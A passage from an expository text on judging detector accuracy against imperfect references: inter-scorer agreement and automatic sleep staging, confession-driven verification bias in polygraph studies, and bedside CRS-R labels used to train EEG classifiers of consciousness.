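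| Stage | Agreement with majority, Rosenberg and Van Hout | Agreement with majority, Nikkonen and colleagues | Kappa, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 84% | 86% | 0.70 |
| N1 | 63% | 66% | 0.24 |
| N2 | 85% | 86% | 0.57 |
| N3 | 67% | 89% | 0.57 |
| REM | 91% | 92% | 0.69 |
| All stages | 83% | 86% | 0.76 |

In the last column, the overall kappa is higher than the kappa for any single stage. That cannot happen within one set of data, because overall kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for each stage against the rest. It probably happened here because *Polysomnography in Transition*, a review, took the overall figure from seven studies and the figures for single stages from four.

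N1 is the hardest stage to score in every column. Nikkonen's ten scorers all agreed on N1 for only 141 epochs, about 4% of those that the majority called N1, and one scorer found three times as much N1 as another. The choice of scorer can therefore change what a patient's report says. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography* (Anderer, Ross and colleagues, 2023) describes one night for which twelve experts' estimates of the time in N1 ranged from 23.5 to 134 minutes.

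*Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reports much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.93 among three experts who scored 30 people's sleep, and attributes it to strict adherence to the manual. Three scorers with the same habits could also agree this closely, even if those habits were wrong.

### What agreement limits

A program can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between experts as a ceiling for automatic scoring. In *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, two experts agreed on 78% of epochs, but a program could still score higher. Suppose there were only two stages, and each scorer were right on a random 90% of epochs. Two scorers would agree on 82% of epochs: the 81% where both were right and the 1% where both were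 wrong. A perfect detector would agree with either scorer on 90%. It would agree with the majority vote of three such scorers on about 97%, since all three would be right on 72.9% of epochs and exactly two on 24.3%.

A detector could agree with a single scorer on more than 90% of epochs, and even on all of them, if it had learned that scorer's mistakes. Its average agreement with a group of scorers is limited, however, because no detector can match more scorers on any epoch than the majority vote does. For Nikkonen's ten scorers, that limit is 86%, even for a perfect detector.

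High agreement between scorers doesn't guarantee low error, because they may make the same mistakes. AASM's *Inter-scorer Reliability (ISR) Fact Sheet* requires sleep centres to check each scorer against the director or a designated physician, which spreads that person's reading of the rules, including any mistakes, along with their skill. Nikkonen and colleagues found that the three pairs of scorers from the same centre had the three highest kappas of all pairs, 0.78 to 0.85, while the lowest for any pair was 0.58. Software can also raise agreement. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, kappa between technicians was 0.35 when they worked unaided and 0.77 when they saw a program's predictions. Kappa would rise whether the technicians scored better or merely deferred to the same suggestions.

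The ten scorers' results also show that their errors were not independent. Pairs of scorers agreed on 79% of epochs on average. If their errors were independent, each scorer would be right about 89% of the time, and all ten would agree on about 30% of epochs, or about a third if some stages were harder than others. All ten actually agreed on 48%, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain difficult epochs, with very few in the rest. Anderer and colleagues found a similar pattern in other recordings, where the share of epochs with complete agreement fell roughly with the square root of the number of scorers, much more slowly than independent errors would predict.

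### Automatic stagers against a consensus

Stephansen and colleagues trained a neural-network program on recordings from several sleep centres and tested it on 70 nights, all from women, that six technicians in three US locations had scored. The reference was the majority vote, and a tied epoch counted equally towards each of the tied stages. The technicians' average accuracy was 81.3% against the consensus of all six, but 76.0% when each was compared with the consensus of the other five. The five-point difference arises because each technician's own vote counts towards the six-person consensus. Against the same five-person references, the program's accuracy was between 83.8% and 87.0%, higher than every technician's.

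The program's accuracy rose as the consensus included more scorers, as expected if part of each scorer's error is random and averages out. When the researchers gave less weight to epochs on which the technicians disagreed, accuracy rose from 87% to 94%, so most of the program's disagreements with the consensus were on those epochs. This weighting makes any detector look more accurate, so weighted and unweighted results are not comparable.

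Guillot and colleagues published the two Dreem open datasets, one with recordings of 25 healthy volunteers and the other with recordings of 55 patients with sleep apnoea. In each set, five technicians from three centres scored every night. A majority vote decided each epoch's stage. Ties, which affected 7% to 10% of epochs, went to the scorer who agreed best with the others on that night. The researchers report F1, which combines the detector's sensitivity to a stage with the share of its calls of that stage that are correct, averaged over stages in proportion to how common they are. Their program, SimpleSleepNet, scored slightly higher than the best technician in both groups.

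That comparison favoured the program in two ways. The study scored each technician against the other four, but the program against the four most reliable, so the weakest scorer was part of the reference for most technicians but not for the program. The program was also trained and tested on the consensus of the same four people, although on different nights. When the researchers trained it on the apnoea patients and tested it on the healthy volunteers, its F1 fell from 89.9% to 84.8%, below the average technician's. When they swapped the two groups, it fell from 88.3% to 62.6%. The patients and the recording equipment changed as well, so these drops do not show how much the program had benefited from training on the same people's scoring.

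*SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) removed the second advantage by testing a stager, SOMNUS, that had never trained on the Dreem recordings. SOMNUS combines several networks, and it still beat the best technician by more than four points of macro-F1 in both groups. These scores are lower than Guillot's F1 scores because macro-F1 gives every stage equal weight, so rare, difficult N1 counts for as much as common N2.

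| Test | Measure | Average scorer | Best scorer | Automatic stager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephansen and colleagues, 70 women | Accuracy | 76.0% | 79.7% | 83.8% to 87.0% |
| Guillot and colleagues, healthy | F1 | 86.8% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Guillot and colleagues, apnoea | F1 | 84.8% | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Dei Rossi and colleagues, healthy | Macro-F1 | not given | 80.8% | 85.2% |
| Dei Rossi and colleagues, apnoea | Macro-F1 | not given | 75.9% | 80.2% |

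In *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder*, a second technician re-scored 31 nights without seeing the first technician's labels or the program's. Kappa was 0.54 between the two technicians, 0.59 between the program and the first technician, and 0.58 between the program and the second. The researchers had picked 21 of the nights because the program and the first technician agreed poorly on them, so these values are probably lower than they would be for an ordinary sample of nights.

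A program can match a consensus more closely than any individual scorer does because training on many people's labels has averaged out their random mistakes, leaving its output closer to the truth than any one person's. It can also do so because it has learned a convention that most scorers share, whether or not that convention is correct. SOMNUS was not trained on the Dreem technicians' labels, but it was trained on those of other technicians who follow much the same rules, so its result does not rule out a shared convention.

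Evidence from outside the scoring would help decide. Stephansen and colleagues used their program's output to identify narcolepsy, a disorder in which sleep stages mix abnormally, and reached 91% sensitivity and 96% specificity on test data, so the output must contain real information about sleep. But the usual diagnosis of narcolepsy relies partly on human staging of daytime naps, and a good diagnosis does not require the right stage in every epoch.

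### Soft labels

*Soft labels* record the share of scorers who chose each stage, so they keep the minority opinions that a majority vote discards. Anderer and colleagues give the example of an epoch that seven experts scored as N2, four as N1 and one as wake. Its consensus label is N2, and its soft label is 58% N2, 33% N1 and 8% wake. Sleep researchers call a graph of these shares through the night a hypnodensity.

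Consensus labels can also distort the total time assigned to a stage. N1 often comes second in the vote, so a majority rule tends to undercount it. In the night scored by twelve experts, the consensus contained 62 minutes of N1, while the experts individually scored an average of 78.

Developers can train on soft labels, as *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases* (2022) does with three sets of recordings, so that the program learns to make less confident predictions where the experts disagreed. Programs can also estimate this disagreement without data on it. Dei Rossi and colleagues found that disagreement among their networks predicted where the technicians disagreed, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. But if every scorer misreads an epoch in the same way, its soft label gives 100% to the wrong stage.

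### Estimating each scorer's errors

Majority voting gives a careful scorer and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each rater is without knowing any of the right answers. It is a latent class model that, like Hui and Walter's, assumes independent errors. Applying it to sleep staging takes four steps.

1. Guess the stage of every epoch, usually by majority vote.
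2. Treat the guesses as true, and draw up an *error table* for each scorer, which gives the share of true N2 epochs that the scorer called N2, the share called N3, and so on. Also count how common each stage is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each stage for every epoch. The probability that the true stage is k is proportional to

   π(k) × e₁(k, y₁) × e₂(k, y₂) × …,

   where π(k) is the share of epochs in stage k, y₁ is the first scorer's label, and e₁(k, y₁) is the probability, from that scorer's table, of giving this label when the true stage is k.
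4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each epoch towards every stage in proportion to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three scorers label 1,000 epochs, half of them N2 and half N3. Anna is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent and equally common in both stages. On average, all three will agree on 470 epochs, Anna will disagree with the other two on 110, Ben will disagree with the other two on 210, and Carl will do so on another 210.

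Anna therefore appears to be right 89% of the time when compared with the majority vote, and Ben and Carl 79% each. The method then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer in the epochs where Anna disagrees with the other two. The weight for her answer is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.039, and the weight for the other answer is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.069. Her answer now has a probability of 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%, compared with zero under the majority vote. This lowers the estimated accuracy of Ben and Carl in the next round, which raises the probability of Anna's answer again.

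| | Anna's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Carl's | Probability that Anna is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| Second round | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| Third round | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

From the third round on, the method uses Anna's label when she disagrees with the majority, and its final estimates of each scorer's accuracy match the true values. Its final labels are correct 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the majority vote.

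The method fails when scorers share errors. Suppose Ben and Carl trained together and always give the same answer, still right 70% of the time. They always outvote Anna, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and hers at 68%. Its labels are then right 70% of the time, while Anna's alone would be right 95% of the time. The agreement within Nikkonen's centres was far less extreme, but it biases the estimates in the same direction.

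Epochs that are hard for all scorers cause a milder problem. The formula multiplies the scorers' probabilities as if each label were independent evidence, so it overstates the certainty of the result when several scorers make the same mistake on a difficult epoch. The method is also weak on rare stages because it must estimate their error rates from few epochs, and the majority vote it starts from undercounts N1.

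*Personalized Scorer Modeling* (Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues, 2026) also weights scorers by error tables, but takes each scorer's table from the errors of a classifier trained to predict that scorer's labels from brain waves and muscle tone. With the resulting labels on the Dreem recordings, the accuracy of their best classifier rose from 85.0% to 86.1% for the healthy volunteers and from 84.5% to 86.0% for the patients. These gains are weak evidence that the labels are closer to the true sleep stages. The tables measure how predictable each scorer is from the same signals that the tested classifiers use, so the method may favour labels that are easier to predict.

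### The bootstrap

A reported accuracy also depends on which people happened to be in the study. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by treating the sample as a stand-in for the population. For 50 people with one night each, it works as follows:

1. Draw 50 people at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the epochs of each person drawn, and compute the detector's accuracy on them.
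3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% bootstrap interval.

With five people whose accuracies are 92%, 88%, 85%, 81% and 74%, the mean is 84%. One draw might contain the second person twice and omit the third, which gives a mean of 84.6%. Five people are too few in practice, because such a small sample represents the population poorly and the interval is too narrow.

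The draw must be of people, not epochs. Some people's sleep is harder to stage than others', so a detector that errs on one epoch of a night is more likely to err on the rest. If each night has m epochs, and correctness on two epochs of the same night has a correlation of ρ, the number of independent epochs that would carry the same information is

total epochs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 50 nights of 900 epochs each and a correlation of 0.05 between epochs within a night, the effective sample size is 45,000 / 45.95, or about 980 epochs. If the accuracy is 85%, resampling epochs gives an interval of about 84.7% to 85.3%, while resampling people gives about 82.8% to 87.2%. Longer recordings would barely help, because at this correlation a night of any length is equivalent to at most 20 independent epochs.

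When people sleep in the laboratory repeatedly, resampling should draw each person with all their nights, for the same reason that cross-validation should keep each person's data in one fold. *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights* reports 82.9% agreement between a program and manual scoring over 430,813 epochs, but these epochs came from 483 nights of only 75 people.

Some published intervals appear to treat epochs as independent. The benchmarking study cited above quotes an earlier comparison of nine scorers on 15 recordings, with a kappa of 0.63 and a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.63. An interval based on only 15 recordings should normally be wider. Lee and colleagues' pooled estimate of 0.76 is far outside it.

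### What the interval leaves out

Even a correct bootstrap interval describes apparent accuracy. This would be true of the perfect detector from the two-stage example if it were scored against one technician who is right 90% of the time, with the same correlation within nights.

| Nights | 95% interval for apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 100% |
| 500 | 89.4% to 90.6% | 100% |
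| 5,000 | 89.8% to 90.2% | 100% |

More nights make the interval narrower around the wrong value, because every bootstrap sample reuses the technician's labels.

Resampling the scorers as well as the people captures part of the missing uncertainty, because other scorers might have produced different labels. In each round, the investigator draws people, then draws scorers with replacement, rebuilds the consensus from those scorers, and recomputes the accuracy. The choice of scorers can matter as much as the choice of people. In Stephansen's study, the program's accuracy varied from 83.8% to 87.0% depending on which technician was left out of the consensus. If the spreads the study reports are standard deviations across its 70 people, sampling people contributed an uncertainty of only about one percentage point either way.

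Drawing scorers with replacement usually makes the rebuilt consensus noisier than the original, because a draw from six scorers contains about four different people on average. This noise tends to lower the accuracies. Five or six scorers are also a small sample of all the technicians who might have done the work. If scorers from one centre share habits, the investigator should draw whole centres, but the Dreem technicians came from only three. Resampling also cannot remove an error that all the scorers share. If they had all learned to call the same borderline epochs N2, each bootstrap sample would contain that mistake.

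## Polygraph tests checked against confessions

Every epoch in the sleep studies had a label, but many suspects in studies of real polygraph tests never get one, because investigators never find out whether they were guilty. If the test result affects which cases investigators resolve, the labelled cases will differ from the rest, and the measured accuracy will be wrong even if every label is right. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*.

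A polygraph records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and often blood flow in a finger while an examiner asks questions. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) describes the most widely used procedure, the comparison-question test. *Relevant questions* concern the crime, such as "Did you take the money?" *Comparison questions* concern misconduct so common that almost anyone will lie or feel unsure about it, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" Guilty people should react more strongly to the relevant questions, and innocent people to the comparison questions. The examiner scores the differences and adds up the scores, and the total determines whether the result is deceptive, truthful or inconclusive.

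### Mock crimes and real investigations

In a typical laboratory study, researchers tell some volunteers to commit a mock theft and then test them alongside innocent volunteers. The researchers know for certain who is guilty, but the volunteers have little to lose. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an expert committee in the United States, explains why higher stakes could raise or lower accuracy. Guilty suspects may react more strongly when they have more to fear, which would make them easier to detect, but innocent suspects who fear a false accusation may react in the same way. Only one of the laboratory studies of specific incidents that the committee reviewed had stakes like those in real cases, and it was too small to settle the question.

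Suspects in real investigations have a lot at stake, but researchers can't be certain who is guilty. They therefore usually select old cases in which somebody confessed. They label the person who confessed as guilty and any suspects whom the confession clears as innocent, then compare these labels with the polygraph results.

### How confessions select the cases

Suppose 100 guilty suspects take the test and 70 fail. Police interrogate only those who fail, and half confess. The 30 guilty suspects who passed never enter the study. All 35 confirmed cases are people who failed, so the test's apparent sensitivity is 100%, although its true sensitivity is 70%. The corrections used for the tuberculosis tests would not help, because they adjust for wrong labels and these labels are all correct.

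The bias remains even if some people who pass also confess. In an example from the National Research Council, 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the test. Of these, 30% confess, compared with 10% of the 100 who pass. A study that relies on confessions therefore includes 60 guilty suspects who failed and 10 who passed, so the test's sensitivity appears to be 86% when it is actually 67%.

The size of the bias follows from a simple rule. Let the odds be the number of guilty suspects who fail for each one who passes. Then

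apparent odds = true odds × (confession rate after failing / confession rate after passing).

In the example, the true odds are 2 to 1 and the ratio of confession rates is 3, so the apparent odds are 6 to 1.

| True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity if the ratio is 3 | Apparent sensitivity if the ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 67% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 92% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

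Only the ratio matters. If both confession rates doubled, the study would have twice as many cases and the same bias.

### Suspects cleared by someone else's confession

Confessions can also distort specificity, as the psychologist William Iacono argued in a 1991 thought experiment. He imagined 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph test no better than chance. Police test the guilty suspect first in half the cases, and don't test the second suspect if the first one fails. Of the guilty suspects who fail, 20% confess, and nobody else does.

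In the 400 cases where the guilty suspect goes first, 200 fail and 40 of them confess, so the innocent suspect in those 40 cases never takes the test. In the other 400 cases, the innocent suspect goes first, and 200 pass. Police then test the guilty suspect in those 200 cases, 100 fail, and 20 confess, which clears 20 innocent suspects. When an innocent suspect fails first, police never test or interrogate the guilty one, so no confession exposes the mistake. In a study of the resolved cases, the coin toss would appear to be 100% accurate, because the sample would contain 60 guilty suspects who all failed and 20 innocent suspects who all passed.

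The effect on specificity depends on police stopping after the first failed test. If they tested both suspects every time, 80 guilty suspects would confess, and their confessions would clear 80 innocent suspects, half of whom would have failed the test. Apparent specificity would then be 50%, which is correct, but apparent sensitivity would still be 100%.

Besides the selection problem, false confessions can make the labels wrong. If an innocent suspect fails the test and then confesses under interrogation, which clears a guilty suspect who passed, the study counts both of the test's mistakes as correct results. Honts and colleagues consider this a real danger where police use the polygraph mainly to obtain confessions. They cite Honts's analysis of the FBI's policy, as an agent described it in court, which estimated that 83% of innocent people tested under that policy would be interrogated.

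### The 2003 review

The National Research Council found 194 separate studies of polygraph accuracy. Only 57 met its minimum standards and had usable data, and most of those were weak. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, 18% of the 57 averaged 2 or better for the soundness of their methods, and 9% for relevance to real use. The council found no field experiments.

Its accuracy index is the same measure as AUROC.

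| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 52 | 7 |
| Examinations | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median accuracy index | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The laboratory figure includes 13 datasets from concealed-information tests, which look for signs that a suspect recognises details of the crime. The median for the 37 comparison-question datasets was 0.85. Sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100% at cut-offs where about 10% of truthful people failed. Small samples explain only part of this variation.

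The committee concluded that, among people not trained to beat the test, it distinguishes lies from truth about specific incidents at rates ["well above chance, though well below perfection"](S3).

It also judged that the typical range of results, from 0.81 to 0.91, probably overstates accuracy in real investigations, partly because of how cases are selected. It added that examiners usually know something about the evidence beforehand, and their expectations can affect how they conduct the test.

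### The dispute over field studies

Charles Honts and Steven Thurber reject Iacono's argument in *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019), a journal of the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners. They object that many cases do not have exactly two suspects, that police usually test the remaining suspects after a failure, and that guilty people who pass sometimes confess later, all of which would reduce the bias. They also call the 20% confession rate arbitrary, noting that one Defense Department programme obtained relevant admissions after more than 90% of failed tests. But a 90% rate in Iacono's example would increase the number of confirmed cases and leave the apparent accuracy at 100%.

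Their better evidence comes from cases that did not depend on confessions. In a 1996 study, Honts rated how strongly each case had been confirmed and found that accuracy did not vary with the rating. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, compared guilty suspects who confessed with those caught by other means and found no difference in scores or decisions.

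These results are evidence against a large bias specific to confessions, but they do not rule out a bias that affects both kinds of confirmation. Police may look harder for physical evidence against a suspect who has failed the polygraph, and both groups exclude guilty suspects who pass and are never caught.

Honts and Thurber also cite a review of 215 exonerations in cases that involved polygraph tests. Before trial, 44 of the wrongly convicted people had passed a test and 23 had failed one. This is better than chance, but the test results may have influenced which cases ended up in this sample too. Innocent people who pass are less likely to face trial, which would make the test look worse. Defence lawyers also have more reason to put a passed test on record, which would make it look better.

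Many field studies use blind rescoring, in which other examiners score the charts without knowing the facts of the case. This prevents knowledge of a confession from influencing the score. But it does not change which charts are in the study, and a chart that persuaded the first examiner to interrogate someone is likely to look deceptive to the second. It also cannot remove any effect that the first examiner's expectations had on the suspect's reactions. According to *Believing Is Seeing* (2018), the evidence does not support the assumption that manual scoring systems make scorers resistant to bias.

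The meta-analysis by Honts and colleagues covers 138 datasets, 59 of them more recent than those in the 2003 review. The correlation between guilt and the test result was 0.76 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments. The researchers attribute the difference to motivation, since accuracy rose with the stakes. But selecting cases by confession would also produce this difference, and the field studies, where the stakes were highest, are the ones that rely on confessions. Among the experiments, which don't rely on confessions, the difference between studies with and without an incentive was not statistically significant. Honts and colleagues call the methods of the field studies "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant" because nearly all of them rely on confessions.

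Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research since 2003 and found no reason to change the National Research Council's conclusions. If a worthless test could score well in a confession-based study, a high score in such a study is weak evidence of the test's accuracy, even if the test is better than chance.

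### Pairs of suspects who contradict each other

Avital Ginton proposed a method in 2013 that requires no confessions. It uses cases in which two people give contradictory accounts and both take the test. In the simplest version, exactly one of each pair is lying and the test's errors on the two people are independent. Then

share of pairs in which both fail = Se × (1 − Sp),

share of pairs in which both pass = (1 − Se) × Sp,

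where Se and Sp are the test's sensitivity and specificity. If both people fail in 18% of pairs and both pass in 8%, the solution is a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. As in Hui and Walter's method, the investigator has to rule out a second solution, here 20% and 10%.

Honts and colleagues report correlations of 0.80 and 0.72 for the two studies that used paired tests, no lower than the average for field studies. But the method depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose an examiner tosses a coin for the first person and then gives the second person the opposite result, on the grounds that one of them must be lying. No pair would both pass or both fail, and the equations would give a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. The method is still disputed. Ginton (2020) defended it in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique*,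 and Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021) replied in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*.

### Screening for rare cases

Government agencies also use polygraphs to screen employees, very few of whom are spies. The National Research Council worked out what would happen if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than its committee thought a polygraph could achieve.

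| | Cut-off set to catch most spies | Cut-off set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Other employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Other employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the first cut-off, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. With the second, the test is 99.5% accurate but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency that trusted everybody without testing them would be 99.9% accurate.

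The same test would look far more useful in a typical validation study, where about half of the people are guilty. With the first cut-off, 83% of those who failed would be guilty. That percentage depends on how many of the people tested are guilty, so it would differ between the two settings even though sensitivity and specificity would be the same.

Verification bias makes the problem harder to notice. If the agency investigated only the employees who failed, it would find the eight spies among them and assume that everyone else was loyal. The first cut-off would then appear to have caught every spy.

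### Designs that avoid the problem

The most direct solution is to establish the truth for a random sample of people, whatever their test results. Investigators can check a larger share of those who fail, as long as they choose at random within each group and weight the results to correct for the different shares. If they verify half of the suspects who fail and a tenth of those who pass, each verified suspect who failed counts as two people and each who passed counts as ten.

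| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 400 | 600 |
| Verified | 200 | 60 |
| Guilty among those verified | 140 | 12 |
| Estimated guilty in the whole group | 280 | 120 |

Among the verified cases alone, sensitivity appears to be 92% (140/152) and specificity 44% (48/108). After weighting, sensitivity is 70% (280/400) and specificity is 80% (480/600). Begg and Greenes published a correction of this kind in 1983. The weighted sensitivity is still imprecise because it depends on only 12 guilty people who passed. Chance variation in that number alone could put the sensitivity between about 60% and 80%.

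Weighting works only if, among people with the same test result, the guilty and the innocent are equally likely to be verified. It cannot correct a study based on confessions, because guilty people are much more likely to confess than innocent people.

Random verification also requires a way to find out the truth, which may not exist for an unsolved crime. The National Research Council therefore suggests ways to keep the evidence independent of the test. Investigators could file the results without acting on them, then collect evidence on everyone in the same way. Agencies might object to ignoring a failed test, so another option is to show the examiner a dummy chart and keep the real one to guide any later investigation. Researchers could also rescore the charts of spies whom agencies had caught without the polygraph, alongside those of randomly chosen employees who took the same test. Agencies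 could also send trained actors through real screening programmes. The researchers, but not the examiners, would know which actors were lying, although the actors would have less to lose than a real spy.

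## EEG classifiers trained on bedside diagnoses of consciousness

Nobody can find out later whether a brain-injured patient who could not communicate was conscious during a test, in the way that polygraph researchers can sometimes find out who committed a crime. Researchers therefore label these patients by how they behave at the bedside and train programs to predict the labels from EEG (electroencephalography), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

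Some people who survive a coma open their eyes and regain a sleep-wake cycle but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this the *vegetative state* or, more recently, *unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*. A patient in a *minimally conscious state* shows inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with the eyes or obeying a command. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, note that minimally conscious patients are more likely to recover and may feel pain, and that the diagnosis is likely to influence decisions about ending treatment.

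### What the bedside scale records

The reference diagnosis usually comes from the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R). An examiner tests hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal, and the scores add up to a total between 0 and 23. The diagnosis depends on particular responses, not on the total. Any one of several responses is enough for a minimally conscious diagnosis, while a vegetative diagnosis requires all of them to be absent. A vegetative diagnosis therefore rests "entirely" on negative evidence, as *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* points out.

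Every qualifying response involves some movement, so a conscious patient who is completely paralysed cannot make one. A deaf patient does not hear the commands, and a patient with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, may hear them without understanding. *Prospective validation protocol for artificial intelligence-assisted standardization of Coma Recovery Scale-Revised scores* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds sedation, fluctuating arousal, body position and differences between examiners to these problems.

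Some of these obstacles come and go, so repeated examinations can change the diagnosis. *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus* reports that, among patients whom clinicians had judged vegetative, a single CRS-R examination found 22 minimally conscious and repeated examinations found 34. Wannez, Heine and colleagues (2017), in *The Repetition of Behavioral Assessments in Diagnosis of Disorders of Consciousness*, examined 123 patients at least six times within ten days. They compared the diagnosis after each of the first five examinations with the highest diagnosis from all six. From their results, Engemann, Raimondo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust EEG-based cross-site and cross-protocol classification of states of consciousness*, expect 6% to 17% of patients to be misdiagnosed after three to five examinations.

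Taking the highest diagnosis from repeated examinations makes it less likely that a minimally conscious patient is labelled vegetative, but more likely that a vegetative patient is labelled minimally conscious. Suppose a minimally conscious patient shows a qualifying response in half of all examinations, and an examiner mistakes a reflex for such a response in 3% of examinations of vegetative patients.

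| Examinations | Minimally conscious patients missed | Vegetative patients called minimally conscious | Conscious but paralysed patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 9% | 100% |
| 6 | 2% | 17% | 100% |

The CRS-R limits false positives by requiring patients to repeat a response. For example, an examiner counts obedience to a command only if it occurs in three of four trials. But Wannez and colleagues' design could not detect either of the two errors that remain after six examinations. A reflex misread as a conscious response in any of the six would raise the reference diagnosis, and a conscious but paralysed patient would be diagnosed as vegetative in all six. The 6% to 17% therefore measures how often fewer examinations lead to a different diagnosis from six, not how often the CRS-R is wrong about consciousness.

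Researchers also disagree about which responses should count as signs of consciousness. *From scales to circuits* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that patients can fix their eyes on an object without involving the cortex, the brain's outer layer, although the CRS-R treats this as a sign of minimal consciousness. Other work suggests that turning towards a sound does involve the cortex, although the scale treats it as compatible with a vegetative state. Even a perfectly administered examination could therefore label an unconscious patient as minimally conscious, or a conscious patient as vegetative.

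### The 41% misdiagnosis figure

Papers on EEG classifiers often say that about 40% of vegetative diagnoses are wrong. The figure comes largely from Schnakers and colleagues, who studied 103 patients in Belgium. The staff caring for each patient agreed on a diagnosis from their daily observations, and a researcher then examined the patient once with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R).

| Staff's diagnosis | Patients | Result of the CRS-R |
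|---|---|---|
| Vegetative | 44 | 18 minimally conscious (41%) |
| Minimally conscious | 41 | 4 had recovered beyond this state (10%) |
| Uncertain | 18 | 16 showed signs of consciousness (89%) |

This comparison used the CRS-R as the reference and the staff's informal diagnosis as the detector. It measured how often the two disagreed, so it doesn't show how often the CRS-R itself is wrong.

Even as an error rate for informal diagnosis, 41% is uncertain. The researchers knew the staff's diagnosis before they examined each patient, which could have led them to find more signs of consciousness. But they examined each patient only once, so they probably missed some signs. The figure also depends on how the state is defined. In 3 of the 18 patients, the only sign was that they fixed their eyes on something, and if that did not count, the figure would be 34%. Schnakers and colleagues acknowledge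 that they cannot exclude false positives on the CRS-R, because there is no better standard to check it against.

Murtaugh and Shapiro Rosenbaum (2023), in *Clinical application of recommendations for neurobehavioral assessment in disorders of consciousness*, correctly apply the 40% figure to informal bedside evaluation. Others treat it as an error rate for the CRS-R. Adama and Bogdan (2026), in *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness*, describe the finding accurately in their introduction but later say the CRS-R itself has a known misdiagnosis rate of about 40%. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditory paradigm-dependent EEG feature screening and representation for distinguishing consciousness states*, give the scale a rate of 37% to 43%. Schnakers and colleagues trace that range to studies from 1993 and 1996, before the CRS-R was published in 2004.

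Most EEG classifiers learn from CRS-R labels. A developer who believed that 40% of the vegetative labels were wrong might attribute almost any disagreement between the classifier and a label to labeling error. The true error rate could be much lower than 40%, or higher among patients with severe paralysis, and neither Schnakers's study nor Wannez's can establish it.

### DOC-Forest

Engemann and colleagues built DOC-Forest, one of the most thoroughly tested of these classifiers. They used 327 EEG recordings from 268 patients in Paris and Liège. Of these recordings, 148 were labelled vegetative and 179 minimally conscious. Clinicians had examined the Paris patients with the CRS-R at least three times and the Liège patients at least five times, and the best result determined the label.

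From each recording, the researchers calculated 28 markers of four kinds:

- the strength of brain rhythms at different frequencies
- the complexity of the signal
- the amount of information that distant parts of the brain appear to share
- the brain's responses to sounds

DOC-Forest summarizes each marker in four ways, using either its average or its variation over time, and either the average or the variation across the scalp. It feeds the resulting 112 features to 2,000 decision trees. Each tree reaches a diagnosis by applying a series of cut-offs to the features, and the forest combines the results.

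The Paris patients heard sequences of tones during the recording. The Liège patients were at rest, so for the Liège test the researchers left out the markers that depend on sounds.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Paris cohort | Same cohort, cross-validated | 0.75 | not given |
| First Paris cohort | New Paris cohort, 107 recordings | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
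| Both Paris cohorts | Liège, 78 recordings | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.89 |

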